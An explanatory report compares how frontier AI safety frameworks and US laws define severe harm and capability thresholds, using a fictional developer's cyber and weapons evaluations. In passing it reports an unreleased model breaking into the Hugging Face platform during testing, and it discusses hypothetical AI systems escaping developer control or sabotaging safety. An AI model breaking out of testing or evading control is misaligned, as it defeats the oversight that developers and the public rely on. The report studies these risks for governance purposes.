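# How frontier AI safety frameworks define severe harm: expert judgement and bright-line thresholds

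## How a safety framework turns a feared harm into a decision

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the limit of what AI can do when it is released. Most are general-purpose systems, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which write text and code, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Some of the abilities that help a biologist or a network engineer could also help someone make a weapon or shut down a hospital. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which of those abilities it tracks and what it will do when a model reaches them. With each major release, the developer usually also publishes a system card, which describes the tests it ran on that model and their results. Anthropic, which makes Claude, also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The report covers all of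 the company's publicly deployed models.

### Origins

The research organisation METR proposed frontier AI safety policies in 2023, and its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) dates the first one to September of that year. This was Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September (Anthropic, 2026). In the original design, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes it, Anthropic defined levels of capability and the protections each would need. It also promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Since February 2026 Anthropic has separated what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, arguing that if one careful developer paused, the least careful ones could set the pace.

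OpenAI (2025) dates its first framework to December 2023. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies, and four more joined them later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies that had published one: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Nine of the twelve policies contain capability thresholds, and eight contain conditions for halting a model's development. Magic and xAI rely heavily on benchmark scores, while most of the others describe dangerous abilities in words.

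Safety frameworks began as a voluntary practice but are now partly required by law. California's Senate Bill 53, for example, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, comply with it and describe in it how they set their thresholds. Some companies keep the legal document separate from their original framework. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its legal duties, and notes there that its older *Preparedness Framework* may define catastrophic risk differently.

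The frameworks also change often. Anthropic's framework reached version 3.4 in July 2026. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had begun to rewrite version 2 of its framework, which dates from April 2025.

### The five links

Engineers who assess nuclear plants or aircraft can draw on records of how often parts have failed. Developers of frontier models have few such records, and they must prepare for abilities that no model yet has. Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), written on behalf of the largest developers, explains that they therefore use "if-then" rules: if a model can do a certain thing, the developer must take certain steps before going on. Such a rule links, in order, a level of harm, a threat model, a capability threshold, an evaluation, and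 a decision about safeguards or release. To see how these connect, suppose a developer called Alder is about to release a model that is unusually good at writing and running code.

**Level of harm.** Alder first decides that its framework exists to prevent cyberattacks that kill many people or do economic damage on a national scale. Most cybercrime falls below this level, and Alder deals with it under its ordinary rules against abuse. Real developers also separate severe harm from lesser harm, some with figures for deaths and dollar losses and others in words alone.

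**Threat model.** Alder's analysts then describe how the model could lead to the harm, including who would act, how the model would help them, and what would result. In their scenario, a criminal group already extorts money from hospitals, but only one at a time, because just two of its members can do the difficult work. If the model did that work, the group could attack every hospital in a country in the same week, and patients would die for lack of treatment. The Frontier Model Forum describes two ways to develop such a scenario. Some analysts start with a catastrophe and ask how AI might help cause it, while others start with what a model can do and ask how someone might misuse it. The Forum recommends doing both.

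Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI closely tracks an area of capability only if the risk meets five criteria. There must be a plausible causal path to severe harm, and tests must be able to measure the capability. The harm must be severe. It must also be "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it in the same way with the tools of, say, 2021. Finally, it must either happen immediately or be impossible to remedy. OpenAI dropped political persuasion from its tracked areas in 2025 because those risks did not fit its definition of severe harm.

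**Capability threshold.** Alder now asks what the model would have to be able to do for the hospital story to come true. In a passage METR reproduces, Google DeepMind defines its thresholds as the minimal set of capabilities a model needs for a path to severe harm. Alder writes that the model crosses the threshold if it gives people of ordinary skill substantial help in breaking into a reasonably well-defended network from start to finish.

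"Substantial help" is a claim about uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than with a stated alternative, called the baseline. Alder's baseline is the internet without any AI.

**Evaluation.** Alder cannot watch criminals use its model, so it needs a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the danger. Its staff build twenty practice networks that resemble a hospital's and recruit small teams of ordinary skill to attack them. They agree beforehand to treat success on ten of the twenty as a sign that the model has reached the threshold. The teams succeed on two networks with the internet alone and on nine with the model.

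The model stays under the line if only the number counts. But the logs show that in three of the failed attempts, the team was still making progress when time ran out. Experts who weigh the logs might well place the model over the line. They would also have a general reason for caution, because OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users keep finding better ways to draw out its abilities. The choice of baseline matters just as much. Suppose the teams would have succeeded on seven networks with last year's AI models. The uplift over those models would be two networks instead of seven, and the model would look nearly harmless with the same score.

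**Decision.** Alder's experts conclude that the model has reached the threshold. The company must now apply safeguards, measures that make the capability less likely to lead to the harm. It can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitor use and close accounts, or restrict access to customers whose identity and purpose it has checked. It can also tighten security to protect the model from theft. Alder delays the public release and gives only a few security firms access until its staff can show that the safeguards work.

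A decision of this kind can come well before release. OpenAI has two thresholds in each area it tracks. A model that reaches "High" needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, while one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it now believed its model Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first model it had placed there. It had earlier thought this possible, and had then gathered more evidence and run more evaluations. The suspicion had already slowed work. Two weeks before the announcement, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that a significant number of Astra-related workloads were paused until they could meet a tougher security standard.

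### Where numbers and judgement enter

Alder's staff used a number for the evaluation and words nearly everywhere else. Each of the five links can take either form, and the published frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic contain examples of both at every link.

| Link | A number or a date | A judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Level of harm | OpenAI counts deaths and dollars | Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning |
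| Threat model | OpenAI compares the outcome with what the tools of 2021 allowed | OpenAI asks whether the causal path is plausible |
| Capability threshold | Anthropic asks whether AI could replace all its researchers at a cost within a factor of five | OpenAI asks whether a model can automate attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" |
| Evaluation | OpenAI sets indicative scores in advance | OpenAI weighs the totality of the available evidence |
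| Decision | OpenAI sets an efficacy threshold for each safeguard | OpenAI asks whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |

A framework that is precise at one step between harm and decision may be vague at the next. OpenAI defines severe harm more precisely than cyber capability, so two careful readers can agree on how many deaths count as severe and still disagree about whether a particular company's network is "reasonably hardened". Anthropic defines harm loosely but gives the arithmetic for one of its thresholds, the automation of AI research. One way to cross that threshold is for AI progress to run at double its normal rate. If a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the efficiency, the combined gain is ninefold, and a year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). This threshold still requires some judgement, because Anthropic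 must also find it plausible that automation caused much of the speed-up.

A safety framework could limit risk directly by stating how probable a harm of a given size may be, as aviation regulators do for catastrophic failures per flight hour. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), published by the developers' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, acknowledges that such limits have the most direct link to the effect on society, but nobody can yet estimate the probabilities reliably. Developers therefore set limits on capability, which is easier to measure but only an indirect proxy for risk. The computing power used to build a model is easier still to measure, but it is an even less direct proxy. The drawback is that the quantities outsiders could check most easily are the least informative about harm.

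Baselines pose a similar problem. A fixed baseline, such as the AI models of 2023, keeps assessments comparable over time, but it may hold back a careful developer while others go ahead with weaker safeguards. If the baseline moves with the market, each new model can pass while being slightly more dangerous than the last. Many small increases can then add up to a large one without any of them crossing a threshold, which the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep".

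### Who decides

Where a framework relies on words, someone has to interpret them. At OpenAI, this starts with the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body whose members are appointed by the company's leadership for one-year terms. The group approves the threat models, reviews the test results, judges whether a model has crossed a threshold and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. Leadership can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". A board committee can review these decisions, and the board can reverse them. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* added the requirement that a model pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before public release.

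At Anthropic, specialists draft the Risk Report and collect criticism from colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment goes ahead. The officer's duties include "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors, normally learn of the decision afterwards. But they must approve the report when the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, that is, on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger other developers' models already pose.

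Outsiders now have a larger role in the process, mainly as critics. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has promised Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire deep access to its models and systems. These evaluators will assess the company's work and publish reports. Anthropic must commission an outside review when a Risk Report covers a model above its threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits important information. At both companies, the people who make the decisions are still also responsible for commercial success.

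That arrangement would matter less if every link had a fixed threshold that anyone could check. Anthropic has had both rules of that kind and rules that require judgement. Its first policy called for evaluations every three months, and in October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished the latest round three days late, a breach that the dates alone established. It also said the extra days had produced better tests, and it lengthened the interval to six months. In February 2026 it had to decide whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, which was harder to establish. Anthropic determined that the model had not, but conceded that ruling this out with confidence took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

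Developers are still looking for better thresholds. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes a proposal in which OpenAI's leaders call for shared capability limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Anthropic warns that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. The question is therefore which of the five links can have a fixed threshold, and what the drawbacks of using judgement are at the others.

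## How much harm counts as severe

Some developers and legislatures have chosen very different figures for how much harm counts as severe. They differ even though the level of harm seems the easiest of the five links to define with a number, since people already count deaths and financial losses after disasters.

### The definitions

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The December 2023 draft had the same dollar figure but referred only to harm to "many individuals".

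Anthropic sets no numerical threshold for severe harm. Version 3.4 of its policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for the most severe harms that advanced AI could cause, and gives existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems" as examples. Anthropic expressly declines to adopt any statutory definition and addresses legal thresholds in separate compliance documents. It comes closest to a measure when discussing newly invented chemical and biological weapons, where it has in mind events at least as bad as COVID-19.

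Google DeepMind also puts no number on "severe harm", the central term of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), version 3.0. Version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) gives no number either, even in its new glossary. It does add a lower tier of capability for risks of "significant but not severe" harm, so assessors must now tell two undefined levels of harm apart.

Legislators have been more exact. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), also known as SB 53, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, by the law firm Latham & Watkins, quotes the rest of the definition: the $1 billion must be in property damage or loss, all the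 harm must arise from a single incident, and the model must have done one of several listed things. Another law firm, Goodwin, summarizes the list in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), including helping to create or release a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, and evading the developer's control.

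New York's legislature replaced its frontier AI law before the original took effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), in March 2026, and it applies from January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that it brings some key definitions into line with California's. Its definition of catastrophic risk lists similar conduct to California's and has similar exclusions.

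The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers "systemic risk", which the EU AI Act defines by a model's reach and its foreseeable effects on areas such as public health, safety and fundamental rights. The definition includes no casualty figure.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework also uses the term "severe harm", but with a different meaning from the Preparedness Framework. The risks it covers include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage or losses, in a single incident. Both frameworks apply at once. When OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework in May, it described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

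| Text | Term | People | Money | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Severe harm | Death or grave injury of thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage | None in the definition |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Severe harm | More than 50 deaths | $1 billion of property damage or losses | Single incident; material contribution; the figures are examples |
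| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Catastrophic risk | No figure | No figure | Plain meaning; "most severe potential harms" |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Severe harm | No figure | No figure | Separate tier for "significant" harm |
| California, SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | Death or serious injury of more than 50 | More than $1 billion of damage to property or loss of it | Single incident; material contribution; listed conduct |
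| New York, RAISE Act | Catastrophic risk | As in California | As in California | Similar conduct and exclusions |
| EU Code of Practice | Systemic risk | No figure | No figure | Effects on health, safety, rights or society |

### What the figures leave open

Even with a numerical threshold, assessors must first agree on what to count. Suppose a gas attack kills two people and seriously injures sixty. California's definition counts both deaths and serious injuries, so the toll is 62, which exceeds its threshold. The example in OpenAI's Governance Framework mentions only deaths, so the toll is two. OpenAI could still call the attack severe, since it offers its figures as examples, but the figures would not require it to.

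It is also unclear what counts as a "single incident". In the previous section, the fictional developer Alder worried about a gang that attacks every hospital in a country in the same week. Suppose the gang hits 200 hospitals and one patient dies in each. The death toll is four times California's figure if the whole campaign is one incident, but no incident comes near that figure if each break-in is counted separately. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework avoids this problem by not mentioning incidents, but it also gives no period over which to add up the harm, so thousands of deaths could mean thousands in an afternoon or over ten years.

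Whether harm meets a monetary threshold depends on which losses count. An earlier version of SB 53, which the California State Assembly analysed in committee, covered damage to "rights in money or property". The final law covers damage to or loss of property. An attack that burns out electrical transformers destroys property, but one that stops card payments for a week mostly costs shops their sales, which a court might well exclude. The term "economic damage" in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework would cover both.

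Whether a harm counts also depends on the model's part in it. If a poisoner takes most of a recipe from textbooks and a model helps him correct the one step that kept failing, the model has arguably made a material contribution, which is enough in California. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that New York's original bill was stricter, requiring the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. One poisoning among millions of harmless conversations would hardly meet that test. According to Goodwin, California's law still excludes harm from publicly accessible information and harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

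The most important gap in California's legal definition of catastrophic risk is that it sets no minimum probability. The 50 casualties must be a "foreseeable and material" possibility, but they need not have happened. Two lawyers could agree on every detail of a feared attack, including its death toll, and still disagree about whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of it is material.

### Five incidents

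These invented incidents show how far the definitions diverge. A frontier model contributed materially to each incident in one of the ways California lists, so only the harm varies.

1. A small group makes a nerve agent with a model's help and releases it in a railway station. Sixty people die.
2. A cyberattack stops a country's card payments for several days. The loss is $5 billion, and nobody dies.
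3. Forty separate poisonings over a year gravely injure 3,000 people.
4. An attack on a power grid kills 900 people and does $90 billion of damage.
5. A developer permanently loses control of an AI system, which goes on running on computers the developer cannot reach. It has hurt nobody so far.

| Incident | California | OpenAI, Governance Framework | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
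| 60 deaths | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| $5 billion, no deaths | Only if over $1 billion is property | Depends on the meaning of "losses" | No | No |
| 3,000 grave injuries, forty incidents | Yes, for at least one incident | Not by its figures | Yes | Probably not |
| 900 deaths and $90 billion | Yes | Yes | No | Probably not |
| Lasting loss of control | Not without more harm in prospect | Not by its figures, but it is a listed risk | Not by its figures | Probably |

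None of the five cases gets the same answer in every column. The station attack is the simplest example. It would count as severe harm under one of OpenAI's documents but not under the other, which sets the threshold at "thousands". The attack's 60 deaths are only 3% of 2,000, the lowest reading of that word.

California's single-incident definition covers at least one of the forty poisonings. Forty incidents with no more than 50 victims each could injure at most 2,000 people, so with 3,000 injured, at least one incident must have had more than 50 victims. If the poisoners had injured the same number of people just as badly in sixty incidents of 50 victims each, none would qualify.

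The grid attack falls short of both of OpenAI's higher figures. It would also fall outside Anthropic's definition if judged by the examples, since 900 deaths in one country do not destabilise global systems. But Anthropic asks readers to use the plain meaning of "catastrophic", and most newspapers would apply that word to 900 deaths. Anthropic does not say whether the plain meaning or the examples should prevail when they conflict.

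Loss of control is the hardest case to classify, because the damage lies in what could happen next. California's law lists evading control as relevant conduct, but it also requires casualties or property loss, or at least a foreseeable and material risk of them. That requirement is easy to miss, and Future of Privacy Forum presents evading control as a catastrophic risk in its own right, alongside the casualty figure, which it gives as "50 or more" instead of more than 50. By that summary, the fifth incident would qualify on that basis alone. Anthropic's policy fits the incident better than the numerical definitions do, because one of its thresholds covers a harm that consists entirely of added risk: sabotage that leads to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe".

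The table has no column for Google DeepMind or the EU because their definitions allow several answers for most of the incidents. An assessor at Google DeepMind could call the grid attack severe or merely significant without contradicting the framework. The fifth incident is easier to classify, because Google DeepMind places the ability to undermine human control on its lower tier and reserves the upper tier for models that greatly speed up or automate AI research.

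### Lives against money

Any definition with one threshold for casualties and another for financial loss implies an exchange rate between them. California treats 50 casualties and a loss of $1 billion as equally bad, which comes to $20 million per casualty. The rate was half that in an earlier version of the bill, which, as the California State Assembly described it, set the thresholds at 100 casualties and $1 billion.

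OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives ranges for people and dollars, so the dollar amount per person depends on how one reads them. The lowest literal readings are 2,000 people and $200 billion, or $100 million per person. With 9,000 people and $200 billion, it would be about $22 million per person, and with 2,000 people and $900 billion, it would be $450 million.

These rates affect which dangers a definition covers, although none is a serious estimate of what a life is worth. California's, for example, would value a serious injury the same as a death, because the law counts them equally. On the lowest readings, OpenAI's threshold is 40 times California's for people (2,000 against 50) and 200 times for money ($200 billion against $1 billion). Cyberattacks tend to cause financial losses while biological attacks tend to kill people, so moving from California's definition to OpenAI's raises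 the threshold five times as much for a purely financial cyberattack as for a purely lethal biological attack.

The word "or" has a further effect. An incident with 40 deaths and $800 million of property damage reaches 80% of each Californian limit and crosses neither. A rule could instead add the two shares together:

deaths ÷ 50 + property damage ÷ $1 billion

Any total above 1 would then count as severe, and this incident would score 1.6. With OpenAI's figures, the grid attack would score 900 ÷ 2,000 + 90 ÷ 200, or 0.9, just short of the threshold. But if a reader takes "thousands" to start at 1,000 and "hundreds of billions" at $100 billion, the score doubles to 1.8. None of the texts contains such a rule. Anyone who proposed one would have to defend openly how many dollars of damage it treats as equal to one death, whereas two limits joined by "or" leave that implicit.

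### Severe harms that OpenAI does not track

A harm can meet OpenAI's definition of severe and still get no capability threshold, because severity is only one of five criteria. A risk must meet all five before OpenAI measures the related capability at each covered release and prepares safeguards for it. OpenAI drew on Meta's framework when it wrote the criteria. The other four don't specify a number of deaths or a dollar amount.

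The first, plausibility, is easy to satisfy because OpenAI sets no minimum probability. Measurability is stricter, and probably explains why OpenAI lists nuclear weapons only as an area for further research. In the Governance Framework, OpenAI says that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and also mentions physical barriers such as the difficulty of obtaining fissile material. A nuclear explosion in a city would cause more casualties than any figure in the table, yet the Preparedness Framework sets no separate threshold for the capability to help build a nuclear weapon.

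When OpenAI asks whether an outcome is "net new" since 2021, it also considers the scale, the attacker and the cost. Alder's scenario would count as new because gangs in 2021 could extort money from hospitals, but could not attack every hospital in a week with only two skilled members. Read this way, the criterion excludes little, since almost any attack that a model makes much cheaper would count as new.

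The forty poisonings are numerous enough to count as severe, but they might not meet the last criterion, immediate or irremediable harm, if the police could stop the series after the third. Political manipulation raises a similar problem because its effects build up slowly and opponents can respond. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, a decision that made the headline of Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025), but a year later the Governance Framework again included harmful manipulation, as one of four systemic risks. OpenAI still describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory, and thinks monitoring after release may suit the problem better than testing before it. Google DeepMind has kept a threshold for manipulation, also exploratory, and notes that such harm develops more slowly.

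### Is the bar too high?

OpenAI set a high threshold for severe harm so that the worst risks "receive attention commensurate with their magnitude". Google DeepMind (2025) similarly says it sharpened its thresholds to identify the threats that need the strictest governance. Anthropic wants its policy to stay focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most.

One practical reason to set the threshold high is that the measures that follow from a severe classification are expensive. If a model reaches OpenAI's Critical level, the company must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Constantin reports that the monitoring OpenAI made mandatory for its most capable training runs in August 2026 adds about 20% to the computing cost. If every capability that might contribute to a few dozen deaths required such measures, developers could have to apply them to many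 ordinary uses of AI, and would have less time for the dangers that might kill thousands. Lesser harms also fall under other rules, such as Anthropic's Usage Policy and OpenAI's general safety measures.

But ordinary rules against abuse are a weak substitute for a threshold, because they do not commit the developer in advance to withholding a model that might help kill 900 people. The size of a harm is also a poor guide to priorities without its likelihood. Suppose one kind of attack has a 10% chance each year of killing 900 people, and another has a 0.1% chance of killing 20,000. The first would cause 90 deaths a year on average and the second 20, yet only the second meets OpenAI's definition. Defenders of the definition can answer that societies recover from disasters that kill 900 people and may not recover from much larger ones. That is a good reason to treat human extinction separately,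 but a weaker one for drawing a line between 900 deaths and 2,000.

Google DeepMind's new tier partly addresses this problem by allowing the company to apply proportionate safeguards to significant harms without treating them all as severe. So far, however, the tier covers weapons of mass destruction, AI research and loss of control, but not cyberattacks or manipulation. The $5 billion payments failure would be in neither tier unless assessors judged it severe.

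The high bar leaves out less in practice when large and extreme harms come from the same capability. In OpenAI's Governance Framework, severe harm can start at 51 deaths, rather than the thousands in its older Preparedness Framework. Yet for biology and cybersecurity, the upper two of the Governance Framework's three risk tiers repeat the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical descriptions almost word for word. A model that gives novices meaningful help with a known chemical weapon therefore crosses a threshold in both frameworks, whether the attack would kill 60 people or 6,000. This means the Preparedness Framework covers the station attack, even though the attack falls below its definition of severe harm. The objection has more force against the omission of manipulation, because no threshold for a related danger would cover it.

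### Why a casualty figure rarely triggers a decision

Two very different definitions of severe harm can share the same capability threshold because the casualty figure plays almost no part once the threshold is set. The developer has to decide whether to release a model before any deaths could be counted. When Alder considers its release, it has test scores and logs from practice networks.

Alder would have to make a forecast to apply the figure directly. Suppose 100 groups are willing to attempt an attack that would kill 200 people. If the model raises each group's chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, Alder should expect 0.9 additional successful attacks. If it raises the chance only to 1 in 500, Alder should expect 0.1. In both cases, each successful attack would far exceed California's threshold of 50 deaths. The forecast depends on the success rate, which nobody has observed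 and which Alder's analysts could not determine by defining harm more precisely.

Developers therefore decide on other grounds. OpenAI classed Astra as Critical because, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI could test for these abilities without estimating how many people an attack would kill. In November 2026, OpenAI wrote that it had held back a later model, GPT‑6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. An incident can also change a company's policy even when the harm is far below the threshold for severe harm. During testing, one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, which caused nothing close to thousands of casualties. Constantin names that break-in and the suspicion about Astra as the two events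 that pushed OpenAI to rewrite its framework.

OpenAI also uses its definition of severe harm when it judges its safeguards, which must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of such harm. But OpenAI does not quantify "sufficiently", and the critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the standard "super vague". Even with a precise definition of the harm, a safety team cannot work out from it how much risk may remain.

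Outcomes are a much better trigger for duties that begin after the event, because investigators can then establish that a person was hurt. New York's law has a separate category of "critical safety incident". According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, this includes unauthorised access to a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, if death or bodily injury results, so a single injury is enough.

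## Capability thresholds written in words

Developers decide whether to release a model before anyone can count victims, so capability thresholds are the limits that matter most in practice. Most of these thresholds are written in ordinary words such as "significantly", "many" and "novice". Anthropic says AI is developing too quickly for it to specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, though it hopes its wording will become more specific. Google DeepMind warns that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

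### The current wording

The table gives the main thresholds from version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy (July 2026), version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework (April 2026) and version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025). OpenAI's wording is the oldest of the three. When OpenAI began to rewrite its framework in August 2026, Free Press Journal reported that much of the document dated from 2023 and that the company's models were approaching or crossing its thresholds.

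| Area | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known biological or chemical weapons | High: gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats | Can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain such weapons and use them | Gives "low to medium resourced actors uplift" that results in "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
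| New biological or chemical weapons | Critical: enables an expert to develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or completes the production of a biological threat "without human intervention" | Can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier | The same level as for known weapons |
| Cyberattacks | High: "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". Critical: develops zero-day exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or plans and carries out new kinds of attack, without human help | No threshold in versions 3.0 and 3.1 | Gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to add expected harm at severe scale |
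| AI research | High: equals a capable mid-career assistant for every OpenAI researcher. Critical: a superhuman research agent, or progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months | Could replace all the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation | Progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates", or the model can do a research team's work at a comparable cost |

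Counterfactual assistance is help a person could not have had without the model. A zero-day exploit attacks software through a flaw its makers do not yet know about. In OpenAI's framework, a High capability significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, while a Critical capability opens a new route with "no ready precedent".

Frameworks can set very different thresholds for the same danger. If AI tripled the pace of AI research for a year, that would meet Anthropic's threshold, which requires only a doubling, but the speed-up would be too small for OpenAI's Critical level. Google DeepMind's assessors would have to judge whether three times is "substantially" faster, and would almost certainly decide that it is.

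It is harder to see where two people will disagree about the same text than to see where companies differ, which only requires comparing their documents. Readers usually disagree because a word has borderline cases. In these thresholds, the borderline cases concern how much help the model gives, how many systems it can attack, what the help is compared with, and who receives it. The following examples return to the fictional developer Alder, which now has several models to classify.

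### Degree

The words "significantly", "meaningful", "sufficient" and "substantially" all imply a minimum without specifying it. Newer documents still rely on such words. For example, OpenAI's Governance Framework of May 2026 describes cyber risk partly as "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for attackers.

Suppose Alder wants to know whether a model can "significantly help" science graduates make a known weapon. Its staff design a harmless laboratory project of similar difficulty, with six stages that must all succeed. A graduate has a 50% chance of getting through each stage without the model and a 60% chance with it.

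One assessor calls the model's help modest because it raises the graduates' chance of success at each stage by ten percentage points, from 50% to 60%, and they still fail 40% of the time. Another multiplies the chances across all six stages and calls the help significant because it roughly triples the chance of finishing the whole project, from about 1.6% (0.5⁶) to about 4.7% (0.6⁶). Out of 1,000 graduates who tried, about 16 would succeed without the model and 47 with it.

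Both assessors have read the threshold carefully and agree on every result, but they disagree about whether to measure help at each stage or over the whole project. If help is measured over the whole project, they also disagree about whether to use the ratio (three times as many) or the difference (three more in every hundred). Anthropic's wording does not specify which measure to use. Further testing would make the figures more precise but would not resolve the disagreement.

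### Quantity

OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many" hardened critical systems. Suppose Alder gives a model twelve programs that run power stations, hospitals and railways. Working alone, the model breaks into one program, which is used in 300 power stations, and fails with the other eleven.

An assessor who counts each installation as a system finds 300 vulnerable systems, which is clearly "many". Another counts each program as a system and finds one out of twelve. Replacing "many" with "at least twenty" would not bring them to the same answer, because they disagree about what a system is. A usable threshold would also have to define the unit, which would take more words than stating the number.

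The exploits must also be "of all severity levels". Read literally, this excludes a model that finds only the most dangerous flaws and misses the trivial ones, which cannot have been the intent. When OpenAI announced that Astra had reached this level, it left the phrase out of its plain-language summary of the level. It also changed "without human intervention" to "without a person guiding each step", which seems to allow a person to step in occasionally.

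### Baseline

All three developers compare a model's help with a baseline, but their baselines differ. For biological and chemical threats, OpenAI uses unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. For AI research, it uses its own researchers' situation in 2024. Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI for its misuse levels. In its threshold for new weapons, Anthropic gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

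Anthropic's threshold for known weapons does not specify a baseline. Suppose the science graduates complete 20% of a set of test tasks with the best AI of 2023, 55% with a free model that anyone can download today, and 60% with Alder's new model. An assessor might reasonably assume that Anthropic meant this threshold to work like the neighbouring one, which has a 2023 baseline. She would then find a gain of 40 percentage points and conclude that the model crosses the threshold. Her colleague might notice that Anthropic included the 2023 date in only one of the two thresholds, and take "help" in its everyday sense, as help beyond what people already have. He would find a gain of five points.

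Stating a date narrows the disagreement but does not end it, because nobody can fully recreate the world of 2021. A control group that searches today's web will find guides that people wrote with AI. Testers can restrict the group to archived pages, but its members may have learned their laboratory skills from a chatbot. If the control group completes 20% of the tasks with the archive and 35% with the current web, the choice changes the measured uplift by 15 percentage points. Testers could describe either setup as "tools available in 2021" if they removed the chatbots.

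The problem gets worse with time. In 2023, testers could come close to OpenAI's baseline by removing access to one or two products. By the end of the decade, few science graduates will have studied without AI, so assessors will have to estimate a baseline they could once have measured.

### The assumed user

The same model may be useless to a beginner and very useful to a professional, so every threshold for misuse depends on who the user is. OpenAI defines a "novice" as anyone with "a basic relevant technical background". Anthropic's example is someone with an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Google DeepMind's definition refers to users with low to medium resources and does not mention their education.

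Suppose a model's answers are too terse for beginners but shorten a trained biologist's work on making a known weapon from two years to three months. OpenAI's Critical level covers experts only if they develop something new, so the question is whether the model reaches High. Read literally, the definition of "novice" includes a biologist with a doctorate, because she has the basic background it requires. Someone could object that "novice" would then exclude nobody with any training, so OpenAI must have meant people who lack advanced skills.

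Anthropic's thresholds leave the same gap. Its threshold for known weapons applies to people with basic backgrounds, and its threshold for new weapons does not cover known ones, however much the model speeds up the work. Google DeepMind's wording handles this case better, because a biologist working alone with little money is a low-resourced actor whatever her education. Its assessors can therefore directly assess how much harm the model's help would add.

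Small differences in wording also matter. OpenAI requires the novice's background to be "relevant", whereas Anthropic's example would cover a degree in civil engineering. If a model helps biology graduates a great deal and engineers hardly at all, the biology graduates fit OpenAI's description of the user, but assessors could disagree about whether the model meets Anthropic's threshold. One could argue that biology is a science and that helping some of the graduates covered is enough, while another could take the threshold to be about what a typical graduate can do.

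### Sentences with two meanings

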